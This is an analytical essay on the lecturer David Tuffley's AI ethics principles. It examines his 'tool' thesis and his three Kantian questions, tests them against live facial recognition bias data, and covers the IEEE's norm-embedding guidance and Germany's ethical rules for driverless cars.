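# David Tuffley on AI ethics principles and building ethical machines

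## David Tuffley's work and his view of AI as a tool

David Tuffley is a senior lecturer in applied ethics and cybersecurity at Griffith University in Queensland, Australia. Applied ethics uses moral theory to decide practical cases, and Tuffley's cases come from computing. He asks what programmers owe to the people their systems will affect, which uses of a technology are acceptable, and who is responsible when a machine does harm. For the past decade he has applied these questions to artificial intelligence (AI) in writing for students, lawyers and the general public. Most of his advice is for the people who build and use AI, but some of it concerns how engineers might give the machines human values.

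Tuffley studied the humanities and worked in the computer industry before he turned to ethics. In *About the Author* (2025) he lists a bachelor's degree in psychology, English literature and anthropology, a master's degree in information systems and a doctorate in software engineering. A speaker biography, Integrity 20's *David Tuffley*, adds an earlier job as a health surveyor in two Queensland towns from 1978 to 1981. He spent the first half of his career in IT, at large public and private organisations in Australia and the United Kingdom. According to the World Science Festival, which had him on a panel in Brisbane in 2017, he continued consulting after becoming an academic.

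Tuffley teaches ethics as a working skill, mostly to future IT professionals. Griffith University's library announced in *New open access textbook* that a course on professional practice would use his book *Beyond Coding*. The book's ethics chapter, CAUL's *Professional Ethics & Responsibility*, opens by warning that a technically brilliant person can still wreck a career through poor ethical judgment. (CAUL is the Council of Australasian University Librarians, whose collective hosts his open textbooks.) His software engineering background shows in his preference for short tests, ranked lists and defined procedures.

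Tuffley's views on AI are spread across very different kinds of text. The fullest statement is *Human Intelligence + Artificial Intelligence = Human Potential* (2019), a footnoted article in a special issue of the *Griffith Journal of Law & Human Dignity*. *Why we need to stop worrying about our role in a robotic future* (2018), a press article republished by the World Economic Forum, makes much the same case more bluntly for a general reader. He also made it in a radio interview in February 2018, which RNZ's *Join the robots* (2018) summarises. In 2017 he had written about driverless cars. His textbook *InfoTech Governance, Policy, Ethics & Law*, published in July 2025, contains most of the practical detail. Its fifth module, CAUL's *Meta-cognition, Ethical Decision Making, Ethical Theories*, covers moral theory and biased algorithms. Griffith University's *The ethical technologist*, an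 undated essay for working professionals, shares its title with a book he published in 2011.

### The tool thesis

Tuffley opens the 2019 article with his conclusion that AI is "neither good, nor bad in and of itself". He describes it as a tool that extends human intelligence and says its value depends on what people do with it.

Tuffley's view of AI as a tool rests mainly on the idea that technology extends human abilities, which he develops from ordinary devices. He considers someone who looks at a smartphone a hundred times a day already a "functional cyborg", even without an implant, because that person's mind extends into the device. He cites the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can include things outside the skull. He also compares AI with transport, which implies that AI extends thinking as a car extends walking. He suggests that a person might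 drive 800 kilometres or fly 8,000 in the time it takes to walk eight, and that the driver or pilot is still responsible for the vehicle.

Tuffley goes further in the 2018 version, calling AI "merely a tool" that "only does what we tell it to do and nothing more". His example is the navigation software on his phone, which finds its way better than he can but does nothing else. This is "narrow" AI, fit for one kind of task. He thought "general" AI, which would surpass people across the whole range of human intelligence, was many decades away.

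That forecast has held up poorly, and the claim that machines do only what people tell them was open to challenge when he made it. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, describe a healthcare robot that learns from examples when the duty to protect a patient's health should override the duty to respect the patient's wishes. People supply the examples, but nobody writes the rule. The 2019 wording fits such a machine better, since a person can extend their powers through something they do not fully control, such as a horse.

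Tuffley explains why AI matters by comparing it to electricity, a comparison he borrows from the technology writer Kevin Kelly. A century ago, manufacturers added electric motors to machines that people had worked by hand. Washing machines and refrigerators followed, and with them new trades. Now manufacturers put a chip and an internet connection into an everyday object, and the object can draw on AI from remote servers at little or no cost. Tuffley sees AI, like electricity, mainly as a way to make other technologies possible, many of them not yet invented. He expects new industries and "a multitude of jobs" to follow, as they did with electricity.

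The comparison shows why a single verdict on AI would not be very useful: like electricity, which runs both incubators and electric chairs, AI has many different uses. The comparison is weaker on jobs, because one precedent does not remove the uncertainty that Tuffley had himself described a year earlier. In the 2018 article, he commented that no one knows how many jobs automation will eliminate, citing a survey by *MIT Technology Review* of 19 studies whose forecasts ran from a few million to hundreds of millions.

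His other main example, which appears in both the 2018 and 2019 articles, is medical. Doctors in Japan had misdiagnosed a woman who had a rare form of leukaemia. They turned to a diagnostic AI, which analysed her genome, compared it with more than 20 million cancer studies and correctly diagnosed her in under 20 minutes. It also recommended a treatment, which proved right. Tuffley calls this the first recorded case of an AI saving a life. He concludes that doctors and AI together succeeded where the doctors alone had failed.

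The medical case supports a weaker conclusion than Tuffley draws from it. It compares doctors alone with doctors using a machine. It doesn't compare doctors using a machine with the machine alone, even though the machine supplied the diagnosis by Tuffley's own account. His footnote for the story cites an earlier press article of his own. In 2018, he supports the stronger claim, that a person and a machine together outperform either one alone, with chess champion Garry Kasparov's observation that the best players were people working with AI. That observation covers one game at one time. In both medicine and chess, whether the partnership does better can change as machines improve, so somebody has to keep checking.

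### Fear, fiction and Elon Musk

Tuffley sees AI as only an extension of its users, and he attributes the fear of it as a hostile outsider to popular culture. He argues that the machines of the Industrial Revolution made people anxious and that science fiction grew out of that anxiety. He reads H. G. Wells's *War of the Worlds* as an invasion story that expresses worry about technology. *Terminator*, *Westworld* and *Black Mirror* continue this tradition for a public with what he calls an "apparently insatiable appetite for scaremongering". He also points out that AI, meanwhile, works safely in phones, transport, finance and medicine.

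Despite this complaint about science fiction, Tuffley defends Isaac Asimov, Ursula Le Guin and others against the charge of writing low-grade literature, and he credits Jules Verne with some influence on the American moon landings. He argues that stories shape what people expect of technology, for good as well as ill.

Tuffley's account of where the fear comes from is plausible but thinly supported. He cites no survey of what audiences believe or where they got those beliefs. In his own history, the anxiety came before the novels, so fiction is at least as much a symptom of it as a cause. More seriously, a fear that comes from fiction can still be justified, as when a child correctly learns from a fairy tale that wolves are dangerous.

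The Ethics Centre's recent essay *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* describes a worry about AI that Tuffley's explanation does not fit. The writer recalls first meeting the idea of superhuman machine intelligence in something that read as science fiction, and for decades thought it was real but distant, a matter for grandchildren. That changed about a year before the essay, when AI systems had begun to book flights, send emails and run experiments. This is one person's testimony, but it shows a reader who got the idea from fiction and began to worry because of what actual systems did.

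Tuffley makes a better argument in the 2018 article, based on the history of earlier technology. Industrial machinery displaced potters and weavers, but more jobs appeared than vanished. Office computers made the typing pool redundant in the 1980s, but the typists found their keyboard skills in greater demand than ever. He concludes that past fears of technology have mostly proved unfounded, at least in the sense that the benefits outweighed the harm. This history is real evidence, but it applies to AI only if AI resembles the earlier machines in the relevant ways. That resemblance is part of the tool thesis, so the history cannot independently support the thesis.

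Tuffley discusses prominent critics at the end of the 2019 article. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had compared the development of AI with "summoning the demon". Tuffley says that such warnings from Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking deserve to be taken seriously. He also suggests that Musk may have meant to frighten the public and so push governments to control AI more strictly. In support, he cites a later, calmer remark in which Musk, who had been through complex regulation for his cars and rockets, asked whether the public would be happy for other forms of AI to escape anything similar.

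Tuffley presents this as "one interpretation", and it may be right about the motive, but it doesn't show that the warning is wrong, since someone can exaggerate a real danger to get a law passed. A Griffith University news item similarly contrasts Tuffley's view with warnings from Gates and Musk that AI could "destroy us all", but his quoted answer is about robots taking on dirty, remote or badly paid work. That may reassure people who fear for their jobs, but it has little bearing on the fear Musk expressed. Elsewhere in the 2019 article, Tuffley does argue that the risks of AI are manageable, but his theory of fear doesn't support that argument.

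### The ethics of makers and the ethics of machines

Tuffley's readers need to distinguish two meanings of "AI ethics". One is the ethics of the people who design, sell and use AI, which covers their duties, their professional codes and what they should refuse to build. The other is machine ethics, the study of how to make machines whose own behaviour is morally acceptable.

Cave and colleagues further distinguish between ethically aligned machines and machines with a capacity for ethical reasoning. An ethically aligned machine behaves acceptably, whatever goes on inside it, so a cash machine that does not defraud its customers qualifies. A machine with a capacity for ethical reasoning has to work out for itself what would be acceptable. A device that gives a patient insulin whenever blood sugar reaches a set level barely reasons about ethics, since its designers have already settled the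 moral question. A healthcare robot that weighs a patient's health against the patient's wishes has a real ethical problem to solve. Cave and colleagues prefer a narrower definition of machine ethics as the attempt to make machines behave well by giving them the capacity for ethical reasoning.

Tuffley writes mostly about people. In the CAUL module he defines his subject as how technologists should behave to increase people's well-being, and he spends much of it on the Australian Computer Society's code of conduct. In the essay for Griffith University he describes ethics as what you do when no one is watching. Even the three questions he proposed in 2019 as a test for technology are ones a person asks before acting. He discusses machine ethics mainly where he adopts principles from the IEEE, the engineers' association, on putting a community's values into a system.

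Tuffley draws on two families of moral theory. One is deontology, the view that duty requires or forbids some acts, whatever their results. Its most famous proponent, the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and should never treat a person merely as a means.

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. A utilitarian adds up the benefits and harms to everyone affected, so the simplest version could justify killing one innocent person to save 10,000. Rule utilitarians try to avoid such results by asking which general rules, such as keeping promises, do the most good.

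The CAUL chapter on professional ethics applies utilitarianism and deontology to facial recognition in public places. A utilitarian weighs faster identification of threats and better policing against lost privacy, misuse and the heavier burden on some communities. A deontologist asks whether using the cameras respects human dignity and treats passers-by as more than means to someone else's end. A city could find that the benefits outweigh the harms and still have no good answer to the deontologist's question.

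Tuffley uses both theories in the 2019 article. He takes his three questions from Kant, and he makes a utilitarian case for continuing to develop AI, arguing that the likely benefits outweigh the harm. A reader can therefore accept his optimism about AI in general and still reject a particular use of it because the people affected never agreed to it.

### Values in the design

One objection to the tool thesis does not depend on superhuman machines. Cave and colleagues mention a cash machine that its makers designed to steal customers' bank details. Customers use it as they would any other cash machine. Something is wrong with it before anyone puts in a card, so its value cannot depend only on its use.

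A tool's design can cause harm even when its designer is honest and its user means well. One example of bias in the CAUL module is a credit-scoring system that gives lower scores to people from certain neighbourhoods. A loan officer who uses it carefully and with good intentions may still turn away people who would have repaid. Tuffley himself warns of algorithms with "hidden assumptions or preferences that favour certain outcomes or groups over others". In his essay for Griffith University, he also blames "poor design" for technology that dehumanises its users by forcing them to adapt to it. Both remarks are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is neither good nor bad in itself.

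Tuffley could answer this with his call for ethical design. In 2019 he wanted the people who develop AI to adopt ethical principles as an institution, and in the textbook he recommends value-sensitive design, in which engineers consider the values of the people affected while designing the system. On this view, "use" includes the maker's design choices as well as what the customer does with the machine, so the crooked cash machine is a bad use of a neutral technique. The Ethics Centre's *The question AI can't answer for us* (2026) also places the ethical work at the design stage. It introduces a set of principles called "Ethical by Design", arguing that the reckoning with the internet, social media and the smartphone came too late, and that AI systems already make decisions about who gets a loan.

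The reply succeeds in defending the neutrality of AI as a general technique, but it gives up the claim that any finished product is neutral. A bank about to buy a scoring system needs to know which preferences are built into it, and calling AI a tool doesn't help with that. The makers may not know either, because they can build in a preference without noticing. Good intentions during design won't reveal it, so someone has to run the system and compare how it treats different groups, both before and after it goes into service. The CAUL module calls for IT professionals to do roughly this.

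## Testing whether a use of AI is ethical

A bank or police force that has compared how a system treats different groups still has to decide whether to use it. Tuffley offers two procedures for that decision. One is a set of three questions he put to AI developers in 2019. The other, from a 2025 textbook for IT students, is to examine a case through utilitarianism and deontology in turn.

### The three questions

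In the 2019 article, Tuffley wants people to ask themselves three things before they use a technology:

1. Would it be acceptable if everyone did this?
2. Will it harm, diminish or dehumanise anyone, including strangers?
3. Have the people it will affect given their informed consent?

The questions come from Tuffley's earlier press article about a court case, *Three golden rules for ethical cyber citizenship*. Two cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy had used Skype to transmit images of a sex act without the woman's knowledge or consent. All three questions are easy to answer in this case, because nobody could accept everyone behaving as the cadets did, their behaviour degraded the woman, and she hadn't agreed to it.

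Tuffley presents the questions as adaptations of Kant's "categorical imperatives", but he cites Kant's book as a whole and doesn't trace each question to its source. An imperative is categorical if it binds people whatever they want. Kant thought there was only one categorical imperative, which he stated in several ways, and Tuffley's list is based on two of those statements.

The question about everyone comes from Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will as a universal law. Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he doesn't intend to. If everyone in need did the same, lenders would stop believing such promises, so the borrower depends on other people keeping a rule that he breaks. Tuffley's wording is looser, because "acceptable" could mean that the results would be tolerable if everyone did it, which is closer to rule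 utilitarianism. LibreTexts' *Kantian ethics* explains that, for Kant, lying is wrong whatever its results.

The question about consent comes from Kant's other statement, that people should never treat anyone merely as a means. Someone who secretly films another person gives them no chance to agree or refuse. The word "dehumanise" also fits this statement. "Harm" is the least Kantian part of the list, since Kant defended punishment, which harms people on purpose. In the press article, Tuffley admits that he may be oversimplifying Kant and calls his rules a starting point for discussion.

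Tuffley makes a slip in the scoring. He writes that a "no" to any of the questions makes a use arguably unethical, but "no" is the good answer to the question about harm. Taken literally, his rule would condemn a calculator for harming nobody. He makes the same slip in the press article. His meaning is clear enough, and the corrected rule is that a use is arguably unethical if any one of these is true:

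- it would not be acceptable for everyone to do it;
- it harms, diminishes or dehumanises someone;
- the people affected have not given informed consent.

The answers that count against a use of AI are therefore "no" to the question about everyone, "yes" to the one about harm and "no" to the one about consent. An organisation that copies the questions into an approval form should correct the rule first, because a clerk or program that counts the "no" answers will get the wrong result.

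### Two theories and a professional code

In *Beyond Coding*, Tuffley (2025) gives students a longer procedure with no pass mark. The book's CAUL chapter on ethics starts with the person making the decision. A developer whose team has accepted thousands of dollars' worth of free training from a cloud provider may favour that provider without noticing. Tuffley advises reporting such conflicts of interest and staying out of decisions they might distort.

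The student then looks at the case as a utilitarian would, listing the benefits and harms and quantifying them where possible. Tuffley's example is a project that could launch sooner if its developers spent less time on security. Users would get the product earlier, but a breach could affect thousands of them.

For the deontological side, Tuffley sends students to the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals. He picks out its principles on avoiding harm, being honest and respecting privacy, and treats the code as the profession's collective wisdom, to be used with judgment. This makes deontology easier to apply, but a professional code is an agreement that its members can amend, whereas Kant thought moral duty bound everyone, whatever they had agreed.

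Finally, the student decides. Tuffley says that grey areas have no perfect solution and that the aim is to reach "well-reasoned decisions you can defend and live with". This is sensible advice for a working professional, but he gives no rule for cases where the two theories disagree. He also does not say to whom the professional must defend the decision, and a sales director is easier to convince than a person the system has wronged. The method would be more demanding if students had to write down reasons they could give to the people the decision harms most.

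### Facial recognition in a public street

Tuffley's practice case in the chapter is facial recognition in public places. When police use it live, cameras film passers-by and software scores how closely each face matches those on a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software alerts an officer when a score passes a set threshold.

Police in Western Australia began a trial of such a system in 2026. *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (McConvey, 2026) reports that they used the cameras openly and credited them with a "tangible increase in community safety". According to Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026), the police had scanned 1.38 million faces by early November and the trial had led to 122 arrests. The system had produced 292 alerts, nine of which were wrong.

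Whether it would be acceptable for everyone to do this depends on who "everyone" is. Many people might accept it from every police force looking for violent offenders, but far fewer would accept it from every shop, landlord and jealous former partner. Shops have already tried it, and Orlando, in *How safe is your face?*, cites findings that major retailers such as Kmart broke the law.

The trial fails the question about harm if an officer stopped even one of the nine people the system wrongly flagged. The philosophers Lazar and Benn (2020) argue in *Large-scale facial recognition is incompatible with a free society* that face surveillance does harm both when it fails and when it works, because it violates rights and makes society less free. They would therefore consider the trial harmful even if the system had made no mistakes.

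Consent is the hardest test for the police to pass. They did not hide the cameras, but a commuter who has to cross a square to reach the station doesn't consent to a scan by walking through it. Consulting the public was an alternative, but Burt (2026), in *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA*, reports that a privacy watchdog and Aboriginal advocates called the consultation rushed and inadequate. Under the corrected rule, the lack of consent alone arguably makes the trial unethical.

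A utilitarian could still approve of the trial. The 122 arrests count in its favour, though how much depends on what they were for, how many the police would have made anyway and what else the officers could have been doing. The utilitarian would weigh the arrests against the false alerts, the loss of privacy and the chance that someone will misuse the system later. The police made roughly one arrest for every 11,300 scans. If most of the arrests were for serious violence, many people would think the scans were justified. But the police ran the trial and announced its success themselves, so by Tuffley's advice on conflicts of interest, someone else should weigh the benefits against the harms.

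A deontologist would object that the police examine every passer-by's face to find someone else. The police can reply that officers have always looked at faces in a crowd, and that the passers-by are among the people they protect. That reply is much stronger if the system deletes the faces that don't match. The ACM code also has duties for computing professionals to respect privacy and to be fair and not discriminate, though Tuffley leaves the duty of fairness and non-discrimination out of his short summary.

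Tuffley's two procedures can lead to different conclusions about his own case. The trial is arguably unethical by the three questions, but the textbook method allows the police to go ahead if they can defend their reasons.

### Errors that fall on one group

Nine of the 1.38 million scans produced wrong alerts, a rate of 0.00065%. Those nine made up 3.08% of all alerts, or about one in 32, which is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. Neither percentage shows who the nine people were.

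For example, suppose 100,000 people, in two groups of 50,000, walk past a camera, and none of them is on the watchlist. The software wrongly matches 0.1% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, so it flags 50 innocent people from one and 250 from the other. Its operator can truthfully report that it wrongly flagged only 0.3% of passers-by, but people in the second group are five times as likely to be flagged as people in the first.

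This is algorithmic bias, systematic error or disadvantage that an automated system imposes on some groups more than others. An average hides it even more when the affected group is small. If that group made up 10,000 of the 100,000, with the same error rates, the system would flag 140 people in all. That is less than half the earlier total, but each member of the group would face the same risk as before.

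Suppose, in the example with equal groups, that engineers could change the software so that it wrongly flagged 170 people from each group. This would even out the errors but raise the total from 300 to 340. Someone who only counts errors would reject the change. A more careful utilitarian would also count the harm of concentrating errors in one community, such as repeated stops and a loss of trust in the police, and might accept it. A deontologist could object to the original software's unequal treatment even if it had none of those effects.

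In the CAUL chapter, Tuffley mentions bias only briefly, as one of the harms of facial recognition, and he doesn't mention it in the 2019 article. He offers no theory of fairness in either, so a student who has to choose between making the fewest errors overall and making errors at equal rates across groups will need another source.

Real systems show differences of this kind. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) is a test of one product for British police. The laboratory used 2022 video of 401 volunteers, mostly recruited through acting and extras agencies, walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each. It ran the software on the video with a watchlist of about 180,000 faces, far larger than police normally use, so that rare errors would show up. The table gives the share of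 walks on which the software recognised a volunteer who was on the list, and the share on which it wrongly matched a volunteer who was not.

| Match threshold | Correctly recognised | Wrongly matched: Black | Wrongly matched: Asian | Wrongly matched: White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.7% | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.18% | 0% | 0% |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

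A stricter threshold removed the false alerts, but the software then missed about 17% of the listed people who walked past, up from 8%. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to choose between missing more suspects and wrongly flagging more innocent people. At a threshold of 50, most of the false alerts were for Black women, whom the software wrongly matched 2.67% of the times they walked past.

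All 21 false alerts at that threshold came from only ten people, though the laboratory found the difference between groups statistically significant. At a threshold of 55, there were only seven false alerts, from three people, and the difference was no longer significant. The laboratory called the software equitable at that setting, but with so few errors the test could easily have missed a real difference.

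The laboratory's verdict also depended on the size of the watchlist, because it expected error rates to fall in proportion to the list's length. For Black women at a threshold of 50, that meant about 0.27% with 18,000 faces and 0.027% with 1,800. British police guidance suggests a limit of one in 1,000, so the laboratory judged the software inequitable with the longer list and equitable with the shorter one. Black women were worse off than other groups in both cases, but the laboratory had decided that the difference didn't matter below a certain level, which is a moral judgment as much as a technical one.

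The problem affects more than one product. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that gaps between demographic groups continue in the US government's tests of software that checks one face against one photograph. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the software police use to search custody photographs in a national database. At one setting, the software returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects.

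British police forces had already faced the choice between results and fairness with that database. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that it says police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups. Better software alone won't ensure fairness, because the laboratory also found that the choice of whose faces to search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm.

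### Objections to the three questions

Tuffley asks whether everyone could do "it" but gives no guidance on how to describe "it". The description matters because Kant's test applies to the principle on which a person acts, and people can describe the same act in many ways. "Scan the face of anyone I like" fails, but "Scan faces to find people wanted for violent crimes, and delete the rest" might pass. A police chief could make almost anything pass by adding details such as a particular city and date, since the principle would then apply to so few people that few would mind if they all followed it.

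A Kantian would answer that the description must be honest, including only the details that affected the decision. If the chief would run the same cameras in another city, or on a Wednesday, then Perth and Tuesday aren't part of his principle. If he would also use them to identify protesters, then "people wanted for violent crimes" isn't his principle either. This test rules out the worst evasions, but people can still honestly disagree about how broadly to describe a policy. A police force would do well to write down its purpose before it switches on the cameras, so that others can see when that purpose has changed.

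Consent raises a different problem, because nobody can get it from everyone who walks down a street. Even the National Physical Laboratory depended on video from ordinary police operations. Its 401 volunteers had given informed consent, but they walked among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. The laboratory kept no identifying data on the public and left them out of its analysis. Giving everyone a veto would also be undesirable, since a man wanted for assault would use it. The consent question suited the case of the cadets because they needed only one woman's agreement and could have asked her.

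The best reply is to ask whether the people affected could reasonably agree to the principle, and to look for public evidence that they do. A city might require a law that authorises the cameras, clear signs, an alternative route, quick deletion of facial data and a way to complain. This changes Tuffley's question, because informed consent normally means that an actual person has said yes. It also tempts the people running a system to imagine whatever agreement suits them. Proper consultation limits that temptation, so the complaints about Western Australia are more serious than a dispute over procedure.

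The question about harm conflicts with another part of the 2019 article, where Tuffley argues that if a technology saves a million lives for every one it takes, people should keep it and reduce the risk. He compares it to fire, which can burn down a village but was still worth having. But a doctor who knows that a vaccine will kill one patient in a million must answer "yes" when asked whether it will harm anyone, so the vaccination is arguably unethical under the corrected rule.

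Tuffley's million-to-one argument is about whether to ban a technology, while his questions are about using it in a particular way, so they conflict less than they seem to. A city can keep facial recognition and still reject a setting that wrongly flags far more Black women than White men. This distinction doesn't help with the vaccine, because even the best vaccination programme will hurt someone. Tuffley needs a weaker rule, under which answering "yes" to the question about harm obliges people to reduce the harm and justify whatever remains. His word "arguably" leaves room for such a rule.

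The justification would also have to cover who bears the risk. Each person who takes the vaccine accepts a tiny risk in return for protection. But a passer-by whose face the software often confuses with other people's runs a greater risk than the neighbours without getting more protection. A net benefit overall is not a reason for that person to accept the extra risk.

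## Building values into a machine

A developer has time to ask Tuffley's three questions before releasing a product, but nobody has time to ask them in the second before a driverless car crashes, so the car's programmers have to settle the moral questions in advance. In the 2019 article, Tuffley restates the three questions and asks how developers should implement them. He proposes "a set of universal design principles" for AI that poses little or no threat to humanity.

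In *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) describe a similar gap between principles and engineering. They interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency about the government's eight ethical principles for AI, starting with the three or four that each person found most relevant. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, but human-centred values, which include human rights and autonomy, came up in only three. A principle that broad may have given the engineers little to act on, and the low count doesn't prove they were indifferent to human rights.

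### Consensus and "moral DNA"

Tuffley argues that principles meant for everyone should represent the consensus of everyone with a stake in them. He contrasts this "bottom-up approach" with rule by decree, and he expects the principles to change as dissenters make their case. A practical reason to prefer consensus, which he doesn't give, is that AI developers around the world have no common government that could enforce a decree.

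He considers the IEEE well placed to produce such principles because it has about 420,000 members in 160 countries. He summarises eight areas of its guidance as the proposed "moral DNA" of AI:

1. **General principles:** AI should respect human rights, bring the greatest benefit to humanity and nature, and limit harm.
2. **Embedding values:** developers should find a community's norms, put them into the system and correct any mismatch.
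3. **Research and design:** organisations should put human wellbeing, empowerment and freedom at the centre of development.
4. **Advanced AI:** future systems are likely to change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
5. **Personal data:** people need to be able to define, access and manage the data that make up their identity.
6. **Autonomous weapons:** systems designed to cause physical harm raise additional ethical problems.
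7. **Economic and humanitarian issues:** technology that reduces the need for human intervention in daily life deserves careful attention.
8. **Law:** ethical problems with AI usually become legal ones, such as liability for driverless-car accidents.

Several of these are topics rather than principles because they come from the chapters of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). Just over a hundred people wrote this first version in committees and then asked for public comments. Tuffley calls the document a consensus view of AI communities globally, which is a strong claim for a discussion draft.

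His summary is also more optimistic than the original. The committee on advanced AI wrote that future systems "may" transform the world, but Tuffley writes that they "are likely to". He leaves out its warning that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable. He also omits the weapons committee's recommendation that people keep meaningful control of weapons.

The later First Edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* is a better starting point for a developer. It lacks the chapters on weapons and advanced AI, which the IEEE could not include in time, but its eight general principles are requirements. For example, developers must provide evidence that a system works and is fit for its purpose, and people should always be able to find out the basis for a particular decision.

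### Finding, implementing and checking norms

Of Tuffley's eight areas, embedding values most directly affects how a machine behaves. The IEEE thinks engineers cannot yet program a value such as fairness directly, but can program norms, which are instructions to act in defined ways in defined contexts. For example, an engineer can implement the norm "Do not stand too close to people" by choosing a minimum distance. The IEEE reasons that a machine that follows a community's network of norms will also reflect that community's values.

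Designers begin by defining the community, which may be as small as a nursing home, and the machine's job there. They can look up the law, but they have to learn other norms by studying how people behave and speak. This study must include vulnerable people as well as the dominant group, so the designers of a care robot should ask both residents and managers. A resident might choose how often the robot checks on them, but could not make it insult other groups, because the community's norms override personal preferences. Human rights limit which community norms a designer may implement.

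Engineers can implement the norms in two broad ways. In a top-down system, they write the norms out and the software checks possible actions against them. In a bottom-up system, the machine learns from experience, somewhat as a child slowly learns what is acceptable. Norms will conflict in either kind of system, as when a resident asks the robot not to tell the nurse about a fall. The IEEE wants designers to study how people rank such norms and to make the system record how it resolves each conflict.

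Researchers are still working on this step. Scallan (2026), in *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here*, reports on a tutorial in Manchester on SLEEC, a framework for turning people's expectations of a machine into precise rules that engineers can check. Another talk covered handling disagreement between moral theories by treating them as voters. In a Borda count, for example, each theory ranks the possible actions and gives more points to those it ranks higher. This produces a definite answer, but somebody still has to choose which theories to include.

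Finally, designers test whether the machine's behaviour fits the community's norms, before release and throughout its working life. The fit need not be exact, since people may expect a robot to destroy itself to prevent harm to a person but would not expect that of a nurse. Norms also change, as they did when people began using mobile phones in public, so a machine that fitted well at first may need correcting later. The IEEE also wants outsiders to be able to check the fit, though it acknowledged in its 2016 draft that there was no agreed way to certify it.

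Tuffley calls for universal principles, while the IEEE considers a universal set of norms unrealistic. The two views are compatible if every developer follows the same procedure for identifying, implementing and evaluating norms, but the norms themselves differ from place to place. This works for a robot that stays in one nursing home, but is harder to apply to a car that drives through many communities in a day.

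### Germany's rules for driverless cars

In 2017, Germany's cabinet adopted 20 ethical guidelines for automated driving. Tuffley summarised them in an article that The Fifth Estate republished. The table compares his summary with the guidelines in the *Report* (2017) of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving.

| Step | Tuffley's summary | The commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
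| Avoid the collision | The software must try to avoid a collision altogether | The same; cars should also drive defensively so that dilemmas do not arise |
| Put people first | Human safety takes precedence over animals and property | The same, as far as the technology allows |
| Minimise harm | The software must take the action that does least harm to people | Programming that reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable" |
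| Do not discriminate | Age, gender, race, physical attributes and the like must not count | Personal features must not count, and nobody may offset victims against one another |
| Hand over unclear cases | The driver swiftly takes control of morally ambiguous situations | Designers should make abrupt handovers virtually unnecessary |
| Stop | If the driver fails to act, the car tries to stop | In an emergency, the car must reach a "safe condition" without human help |

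Tuffley accurately describes the commission's rules on avoiding collisions, putting people first and not discriminating. However, he presents reducing injuries as a duty, while the commission only cautiously permits it. He also omits a rule that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not. Under that rule, a car presumably could not save its passengers by swerving into someone sitting outside a café.

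Tuffley's most serious mistake is saying that the commission's guidelines require a car to pass a moral dilemma to its driver. None of the 20 guidelines requires this. The commission allows a car to hand over control when it can no longer guarantee safe driving, but only if the driver has enough time to take over. Otherwise, the car keeps control and brings itself to the safest state it can. The commission did write that programming cannot replace the moral judgement of a responsible driver, and Tuffley may have read this as an instruction to hand over.

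A reader commenting on the article in The Fifth Estate points out that the driver may have very little time to respond. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who has been reading and needs three seconds to understand the situation will travel 83 metres before making a decision. Tuffley's version therefore relies on drivers when they are least able to help.

### The trolley dilemma

Tuffley claims that the German rules make the "famed Trolley Dilemma irrelevant" because they forbid software from ranking people by worth. In the standard version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Nobody in this story is worth more than anyone else, so a ban on ranking people by worth does not settle the dilemma.

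The ban does settle some variants, such as whether to hit a child or an old person. In the Technical University of Munich's *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, says that a car must not make that choice by age. He also considers a car on a narrow road between a cliff face and a drop, when a child suddenly appears ahead. Programmers may not choose to sacrifice the driver, so the car can only brake as hard as possible.

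The commission discussed the trolley problem by name and did not fully resolve it. It held that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several, even in an emergency. But it thought that manufacturers could perhaps program cars in advance to reduce the number of victims, provided this lowered the risk to every road user equally. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, because nobody yet knows who will be harmed.

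Suppose six people are equally likely to be in any of the six positions in the trolley story. If the trolley always stays on course, each has a five in six chance of dying. If it always diverts to the track with one person, each has a one in six chance. All six would have good reason to choose a policy of always diverting before they knew their positions.

The argument is weaker on real roads, where people are not equally likely to be in each position. If cyclists usually ride alone and car passengers usually travel in groups, a policy of sparing the larger group will favour passengers over cyclists. The policy might still save lives overall, but it would not meet the commission's condition of reducing everyone's risk equally.

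The commission could not agree on cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only aim is to save as many as possible, so it called for further study. The trolley dilemma is therefore still relevant to the German rules, although good brakes and defensive driving should make such cases rare.

### Problems with fixed rules

The commission had doubts about its rule that people come before property, because damaging a road tanker could cause an oil spill and damaging the wrong equipment could cut off a city's electricity. It kept the rule because engineers could implement it and it had the greatest potential to reduce accidents in most cases. That is a reasonable defence of a simple rule, provided somebody reviews the rule as the technology improves.

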